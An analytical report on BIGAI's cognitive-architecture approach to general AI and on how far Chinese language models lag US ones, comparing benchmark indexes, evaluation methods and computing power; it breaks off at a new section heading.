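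The demand for infinitely many tasks is fairly easy to meet, so how different the tasks are from one another matters more than their number. A computer can generate any number of tasks by choosing pairs of conditions. Under this definition, a thermostat that can bring a room from any temperature to any other also performs infinitely many tasks.

Zhu also thinks the framework would make AI safer. When Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked him in 2023 how people could keep such agents in check, Zhu proposed starting them in a "cage" and gradually widening their abilities and values as they proved safe. He added that developers could control an agent more easily if they could write out its architecture and understand how it worked.

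That advantage depends on how V gets its values. In Peng and colleagues' proposal, developers can either write values in directly, for instance by giving human safety a high value, or have the agent learn them from people's preferences and feedback. Companies already train language models on people's preferences, and values learned this way are no easier to read than any other learned parameters. In either case, Peng and colleagues want systems independent of the agent to limit what it does.

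### The Tong Test

BIGAI proposed the Tong Test to measure progress towards such an agent. *Tong* is the first syllable of the Chinese word for "general". The test takes place in a virtual world and borrows from the developmental tests that psychologists give to infants.

It covers five kinds of ability (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), each with five levels, and adds the five levels of value. Testers break each task down into the levels it requires. Cleaning a table, for example, might need vision at level 2, motor skill and reasoning at level 3, and value at level 2. An agent's score in each dimension is the highest level it can manage, so each agent gets six scores.

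To test values, the testers give the agent no instructions. They might put it in a room with a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table and see whether it moves the cup. Peng and colleagues consider the testing of values the main difference from earlier tests, which measured only ability.

Some of the test's design choices would make scores hard to interpret. If a system lacks one of the abilities, as a language model lacks motor control, the platform supplies the missing part from a built-in library, so the score partly measures the library. Peng and colleagues proposed the test without scoring any system on it.

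Zhu said in the 2025 talk that the test rated BIGAI's own agent as equal to a child of three or four. Since BIGAI designed both the test and the agent, the rating is weak evidence of how the agent compares with other developers' agents. Mindplex's *This test is useful, but it's not meaningful* quotes Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher in the field, who would treat such tests as "useful tools to play with, rather than as definitive measurement devices". He doubts that anyone can measure general intelligence the way they measure temperature.

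### Tong Tong and its simulated world

The agent is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who lives in a simulated environment and, according to Zhu, acts on her own desires and goals. BIGAI released version 3.0 on 29 March 2026 and said its mental level matched that of a child of five or six. He Liang of *Science and Technology Daily* reports in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (2026) that version 3.0 can follow complex instructions, plan its own actions and keep its values consistent over a long conversation.

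Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, said that people can trace every step of the agent's reasoning, which prevents the made-up answers common in language models. Fan Lifeng, a BIGAI researcher, said that the agent sets its own learning goals and can search the web, read books and watch videos to meet them. This is somewhat at odds with the slogan about small data, although reading a book on demand is still very different from training on trillions of tokens.

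BIGAI trains the agent in an "AI town" with more than a hundred indoor scenes and an outdoor city. The description closely matches TongSIM, a platform that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) released with its source code. TongSIM has 115 indoor scenes, ranging from cafes to medieval castles, along with thousands of objects and a continuous virtual city with traffic. It also simulates everyday cause and effect. For example, a lamp lights up only if it has power and somebody has switched it on.

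Software produces more scenes by cutting existing homes into rooms, joining the rooms at their door frames in new layouts, moving small objects and swapping some for others of the same kind. Professional designers then remove scenes that make no sense.

Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of system there. In one task, the agent had to find and clear paper balls scattered through a furnished home. A program they trained with a standard reinforcement learning method succeeded in 60% of attempts, while people always succeeded. The program got stuck in narrow gaps and had trouble moving between rooms. In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a space in which 30 pedestrians wandered at random. A person steering it by remote control scored 92.7 out of 100, and the better of two conventional planning programs scored 43.1.

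Sun and colleagues also gave household and social tasks to language models that accept images. For the household tasks, they prompted the models without extra training. The models saw the room from several angles, read a list of the objects in it and replied with commands for actions such as picking something up. In the social test, the model had to question a group of characters about their likes and quarrels, explore a room and find a seating plan that suited everyone. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

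| Model | Choosing gifts | Building with blocks | Understanding buttons | Average of eight household tasks | Seating plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 24.5 | 47.8 |
| o3 | 65.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 22.9 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 16.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 19.3 |

Gemini had the best household average of the 17 models tested, at 24.5, and Sun and colleagues conclude that language models are still far from handling everyday physical tasks. The results on blocks and buttons support this conclusion, since GPT-5 did no better there than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

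The seating test points the other way. Choosing seats for people with conflicting wishes calls for the social reasoning that Zhu's group says language models lack, and GPT-5 scored half as much again as GPT-4o. It was also the best of the ten models in that test at satisfying strong preferences ahead of weak ones. (The characters themselves run on language models, which may have made them easier for another language model to deal with.)

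Sun and colleagues list no score for Tong Tong in either table. The programs they trained used ordinary reinforcement learning, so their paper shows that the simulated world works but does not test CUV.

On 6 March 2026 BIGAI also presented OmniXtreme, which uses one algorithm to control humanoid robots through backflips, martial arts kicks and Thomas flares, a gymnastic move. Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports high success rates on real machines and a training process with two stages instead of the usual one. Language models do not attempt these physical tasks, but a robot can perform them without understanding why it is doing so.

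### Language models inside BIGAI's own systems

BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models, but its researchers still use them. In TongSIM, language models help control the characters, and image-reading models determine what the simulated crowds do.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), by researchers at BIGAI and Peking University, presents ValuePlanner, a system meant to let an agent act on its values before anything goes wrong. Simpler agents act only when an internal need becomes urgent, as when a cleanliness gauge falls too low. ValuePlanner has two layers. In the upper layer, a language model called the Cognitive Governor weighs values against one another and chooses a subgoal in symbolic form. The lower layer uses explicit symbols to work out the actions. If a robot values both tidiness and quiet, for example, the upper layer might put off vacuuming while a baby sleeps,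 and the lower layer might work out how to fold the laundry instead.

This is consistent with Zhu's stated view as long as the language model is one part of a larger design. But here the model is used to weigh values, which Zhu had argued language models lack, and the paper describes reasoning about such trade-offs as a strength of language models. His colleagues seem to have found that a model trained on human writing has learned a good deal about what people value and how they settle conflicts, even if someone has to tell it which values to serve.

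### What scaled models have done since

In May 2026, the Caixin commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* described the "brute-force era" of AI as hitting a wall. Results over the following months counted against that claim, most clearly those on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive puzzles without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, much like the crow at the junction. At launch, people could solve every puzzle, while the best models scored under 1%.

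By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup. The developers did more than enlarge their models, and part of the 30-point gap between OpenAI's two scores evidently came from the software around the model. But these are still language models built on pre-training, and they can work out an unfamiliar situation from a few attempts. Zhu's parrot could do only what it had been trained to do, so it is hard to go on calling these models parrots in his sense.

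Zhu's point about data holds up better, at least in one form. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10.5 billion words. Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 33.5 trillion tokens, more than two thousand times as much even after allowing for words that make up several tokens. Children need far less than that. But once trained, a large model can pick up a new task from very few examples, and a developer pays for pre-training only once. Whether this counts as "small data" depends on whether one compares the training run with a child's lifetime or with the evolution that came before it, a question Zhu's essay left open.

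The companies have meanwhile taken up part of Zhu's programme. He wanted machines to learn from a large number of tasks, and Alibaba credited much of Qwen3.5's progress to adding every reinforcement learning environment it could think of. Eddie Wu wants future models to learn from raw data about the physical world. The companies combine this approach with big data, and the evidence so far suggests that the combination works better than either Zhu or the early advocates of pure pre-training expected.

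Scaled models still lack goals of their own. When Qwen3.8-Max ran its own training for a month, it chose the experiments, but people had chosen the aim. This is less clearly a failing. A company that sells an assistant wants it to do what customers ask, and an agent with its own motives would be harder to sell and perhaps harder to control. Zhu can fairly answer that a robot in a home with small children has to notice the scissors without being asked. But developers can get some of that behaviour with a general instruction to look out for danger, and nobody has shown that the behaviour requires a separate value system.

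Physical tasks provide the best remaining evidence for his view, but that evidence dates quickly. The models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2025 are now several generations old. They were also given only prompts, and results on ARC-AGI-3 have shown how much a better setup can add. A score under 1% on that benchmark in March did not predict the results in November. BIGAI could learn a great deal by giving the same eight household tasks to Tong Tong and to a current model, and publishing both results.

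## How far Chinese models lag behind US models

For most of 2026, the best Chinese language models were roughly four to eight months behind the best US ones, according to evaluators who measure the gap in time. Some popular rankings showed the two countries' best models almost level. The evaluators test different skills and convert score differences into months in several ways.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs public benchmarks and its own private ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) averages nine tests of economically useful work. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by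 users' votes, and LiveBench is a public benchmark.

| Measure | Comparison | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| ECI | open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | July 2026 | about 6 months |
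| UK AISI, hacking only | open-weight and closed models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 3 points |
| Arena votes | Chinese and US models | 2026 | 2.7% |
| LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model | September 2026 | 3% |

### How a score becomes a number of months

Evaluators measure the lag by counting the months since the US frontier reached the score of the best Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's US frontier. It is a forecast because it depends on how fast they improve.

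US models are released at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two US models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, has an ECI score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, has 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, has 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind at launch. Epoch AI also fits a smooth trend line through the successive US leaders, which passes 157.3 around 10 February and gives a lag of 5.1 months.

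Uncertainty about the score affects the estimated lag more than the choice between these methods does. Epoch gives Kimi K3 a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. The trend line passed the lower value in early December 2025 and the higher one in mid-April 2026, so the true lag could be about three to seven months.

The lag also grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. If no Chinese lab had released anything stronger after Kimi K3, the same calculation would have given about nine and a half months by late November. Estimates made on a model's release day are therefore shorter than the average lag over time.

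The lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that they have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 8 points is a lag of about 16 months at the slower pace and about 7 months at the faster one.

### Why Epoch reports both seven months and four

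For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measures the lag by finding the best Chinese model available and the last date on which the leading US model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other on its index as equal. Through the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. US companies built every model that led the index during this period.

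Epoch's later comparison of open-weight and closed models covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, and an average lag of only four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months:

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

A generous rule for ties explains most of the difference. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

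Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 in that dataset. This is above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on 18 November 2025. By the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But if the resampling lets it tie with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag drops to about two and a half months with the same scores, because the next leading models arrived on 5 February 2026.

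The remaining month is probably there because the frontier advances in steps and Epoch counts from the last day the matched US model still led, which can be long after that model's release. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six or seven months is a better central estimate.

The two comparisons also cover different models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, but the open group leaves out closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6 in Epoch's September data, against 151.0 for Kimi K2.6.

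### What CAISI's 14-fold odds mean

CAISI borrows its method from the statistics of school and psychological tests. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then finds the ability scores and difficulty scores that best fit all the results. Written on its 400-point scale, the model is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − s) / 400))

The odds that a model solves a task, p / (1 − p), equal 10^((s − d) / 400), where p is the chance of success, s is the model's score and d is the task's difficulty. An extra 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten. In the April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28.

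10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were therefore about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model, though the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 18 given the margins of error. On a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance, and where DeepSeek's model had a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about 60%.

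This gap amounts to only eight months because US models had been improving very fast. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. OpenAI had therefore gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The ratio applies to single tasks, and the gap looks smaller across a whole benchmark. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were only about five times as high. A benchmark contains easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither does, which narrows the gap between their total scores.

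The eight months also average some very uneven results:

| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
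| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It tested V4 Pro on one benchmark each in hacking and abstract reasoning, and the model did badly on both. More weight on mathematics and science would have shortened the measured lag.

Three months later Z.ai, another Beijing company, had narrowed the gap. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

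UK AISI reached a similar result on hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks. In the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

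Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. It treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Its testers did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### The argument over private tests

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Because CAISI chose different tests, it estimated a lag of eight months. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that commenters in a popular thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its private benchmarks. Some developers also posted results they considered frontier-level, at a fraction of the cost.

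The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot inspect a private test and a US government body may have reasons to find a US lead. But CAISI has fairly strong replies. It chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, ran DeepSeek's model with the company's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

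CAISI matched the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5. The best support for this comes from Epoch AI's separately compiled index, which gave V4 Pro a score of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0.

One of CAISI's choices in the GLM-5.2 tests does favour US models. It ran them without their system-level safeguards, which the public cannot do. This makes sense for measuring what the labs can build, but ordinary users will find the US models less capable at hacking than CAISI did.

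Critics accuse Chinese developers of tuning their models to public tests. Epoch AI notes evidence that open models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks aggressive tuning is a plausible reason. CAISI's figures seem to fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 against GPT-5.5's 81.0 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 41.7 against 78.0 on the private PortBench. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

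But GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tests, with 73% against 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% against 44% on PortBench. OpenAI may have tuned its model to the public test too. SWE-bench Verified may also have become too easy to separate good models from the best ones, in a way that PortBench has not. The private tests are good evidence that the gap at the frontier is real, but weak evidence that Chinese labs tune their models to public tests more than others do.

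### Measures that show almost no gap

When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked third in the world, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. From this, the writer scaling01 estimated a lag of about one and a half months. The same writer's early estimate using the ECI was more than five months, over three times as long, so the estimated lag depends heavily on the index used.

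At the time, agent work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is especially good at these. The ECI has no hand-set weights and instead estimates from the data how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It also covers areas where Kimi K3 did poorly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The Artificial Analysis index is more useful to a company choosing an office agent, while the ECI is a better guide to how advanced Chinese AI is in general.

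Stanford University's *AI Index* report for 2026 used Arena votes to put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, and called it "effectively closed". The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena scores is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. If the leader scored about 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the US model about 56 times in 100. That is a small difference, but Arena voters mostly judge answers to everyday requests, which several models handle well, so a difference in how well they do a 20-hour task would hardly show in the votes.

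Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar gap on LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September, about 3% below the 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A small difference in score near the top of a test can still mean a fair difference in errors, and DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

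These results help to explain why people speak of China catching up. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who say China appears to be erasing the US lead, and quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research centre GovAI, disagrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that broad measures such as the ECI have consistently shown China months behind. Qian thinks people confuse this gap with China's strengths in electricity, talent or open models, which matter much less for the frontier.

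### From Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5.2

At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, solved 73.5%.

The best open models, all of them Chinese, came closer to the leading US model in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi at 54 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 and the leader, GPT-5.5, at 60. In July, Kimi K3 cut the gap with the leader to three points. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model so far. It beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of professional office work and came first on a test of automating business tasks.

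A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning full control of the target, while the best US models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

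On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the US models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The testers called the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wide margin of error.

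Kimi K3 did not keep its high ranking. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 both scored 60 points, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Kimi K3 had gained three points since July, so Artificial Analysis had probably adjusted its scores. By mid-September, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times.

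Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. That put the gap at 18 points in late November, compared with three in August.

Much of this increase comes from a change of method. Version 5.0 gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each, according to Raschka, an AI researcher who tracks these indexes. Scores fell sharply under the new method, which is probably why Qwen3.8-Max went from 58 points to 40 without getting worse. A harder index spreads out the strongest models' scores, so an 18-point gap on the new scale cannot be compared with a three-point gap on the old one.

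Estimates in months are easier to compare over time, and they changed much less. Ahmed reports an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Nine months is the upper end of the range in Ahmed's headline. The lag probably grew in the autumn, because US labs released several strong models, but by a month or two rather than sixfold.

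### Where Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu stand

The table gives Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026 and the Artificial Analysis scores from August, before the method changed. The lag is the time from when Epoch's US trend line passed a model's score to the model's release.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Lag at release (months) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | – | 63 |
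| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | – | 61 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 | 60 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 156.4 | 6½ | 58 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 8 | 53 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8½ | 53 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | – | – | 60 |

Alibaba was close behind Moonshot on both measures, and the difference on the ECI was well within the margin of error. GLM-5.3 was two points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba also did well with small models. Willison noted that Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, came within a point of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 1.7 trillion. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest large model, ranked sixth on Code Arena in November.

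Epoch AI's September list included no model from Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance, so it can't be used to estimate how many months these companies lag. The best recent evidence for Tencent is its own report that Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. If that is right, Tencent has moved from well behind the leaders to near the front of the Chinese group in about seven months, though one index is weak evidence of overall ability.

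Baidu is harder to judge, because it has not yet released the next frontier model that Robin Li promised. Its best recent result is a near tie between ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview and Qwen3.8-Max on Code Arena, but that result comes from a small model and covers one skill. The larger ERNIE 5.1 was only 13th on LMArena in May, before several Chinese rivals released their strongest models of the year. On this evidence Baidu is behind Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and probably Tencent in overall ability, though not far behind in building websites.

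The record has a large gap on how capable ByteDance's models are. Its chatbot Doubao is one of the most popular in China, and Bloomberg Intelligence counts it as a rare Chinese AI app that makes money, but Doubao's commercial success doesn't show how good the underlying models are.

The table also shows that "the US frontier" means two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September, Kimi K3's score of 157.3 was slightly higher than the best scores on Epoch's list for Google (157.1), xAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2). These differences are too small to rank the companies, and all three US companies may have improved since. Even so, the leading Chinese labs were about level with most of their US rivals and several months behind those two.

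No lag can be estimated for BIGAI, because it offers no general language model, and Epoch, CAISI and Artificial Analysis all measure how well such models answer questions or use a computer. BIGAI itself rates its agent, Tong Tong, as equal to a child of five or six. Calculating a lag would require scores for Tong Tong and successive US systems on the same test, and the date when a US system first reached Tong Tong's score.

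### US models that the public cannot use

Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because evaluators can only include models they have access to and US labs do not release everything they build. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its own staff on 24 February 2026 and to selected outside partners on 7 April, but did not put on general sale. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, a model of about that level, on 23 April. If scaling01's estimate is right, a US lab had a model of that level internally about two months before one was released publicly.

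The backward-looking gap depends on when US labs first reached the level that Chinese models have now. If US labs usually have a model two months before its release, and Chinese labs release theirs at once, the true lag is two months longer than the lag between public releases. But Chinese labs also need time between training and release, which makes the difference smaller. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, so Chinese labs' delays may be growing.

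Unreleased models have a larger effect on forecasts of the gap. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores and forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The forecast assumes that Chinese labs keep improving at their recent rate. scaling01 also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back even stronger models at the time. If so, Chinese labs would need longer to match the best US model of the day.

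## Whether computing power sets the limit

Chinese labs have stayed within months of Anthropic and OpenAI while using far fewer chips, and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

One group thinks chips decide who leads. Anthropic, which competes with these labs, writes that they have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power limits them. It says they have kept up by exploiting gaps in US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and by copying from US models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a milder case. It predicted that Chinese models would match US ones on benchmarks that year, which did not quite happen, but argued that the larger US stock of chips would still give the United States an economic and technological advantage.

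The other group thinks the controls achieve little, or backfire. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the kind of computing power behind Anthropic's Mythos model was "abundantly available in China", where he said some fully powered data centres stood empty (TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns of "enormous" China compute capacity*). He also argues that China should stay reliant on American technology, because otherwise it will develop chips outside US control. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but people without that interest, such as Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, also expect controls to speed up China's chip industry (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal).

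The two groups often mean different things when they call computing power a limit. A lab needs chips for experiments, for the final training run, and for serving users. A country can have enough chips for one of these uses but not for all three.

### How large the gap is

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both count a chip with half the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as half an H100. This method ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

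Spending gives a rough idea of the gap in computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large US companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. That is about 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. US companies can also buy better chips.

The gap is wider between the largest Chinese and American sites. Huawei, the telecoms company that makes China's most powerful AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Its computing capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent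 of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

Epoch worked this out mostly from satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and estimated electricity use from that. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Power figures based on the site's substation and backup generators were broadly similar.

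Horinger held 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Epoch expects it to hold 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Electricity does not limit this growth. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI infrastructure, estimates that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Chinese chips, so a Chinese site needs far more electricity for the same computing, but China can supply it.

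Comparing individual sites also exaggerates the national gap if China spreads its chips more widely. According to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ*, a Chinese government research centre counted 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each and put China's total at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s.

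### Where "16 times" comes from

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, said the US has roughly 16 times China's computing power for training AI, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, applied the figure to AI computing power in general.

The same study put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Sixteen times that would be about 74 million, more than three times what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will ship worldwide in 2026. Google and Amazon make many chips of their own, but the ratio between the two countries' total stocks is still probably well below 16.

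A large gap in training compute also produces a much smaller gap in ability. On the curve Kaplan and colleagues fitted, 16 times the training compute lowers a model's loss by only about 13%. The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should put the US about 13 months ahead, but the measured lead is about six and a half months. It estimated that Chinese labs close about half of the 13-month gap by training on the outputs of US models, which would explain nearly all of the difference between the two figures.

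The estimated 13-month lead apparently reflects improvements in methods, which let a lab do more with the same chips, as well as growth in computing power. At the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured, a lab would need about 22 months to increase its training compute 16-fold. Doing so in 13 months would require growth of about 13-fold a year.

The small lag is therefore compatible with chips mattering a great deal. Chinese labs have kept it small while using American chips, and the Institute for Progress expects about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027 to come from chips designed in the US.

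### Huawei's Ascend chips

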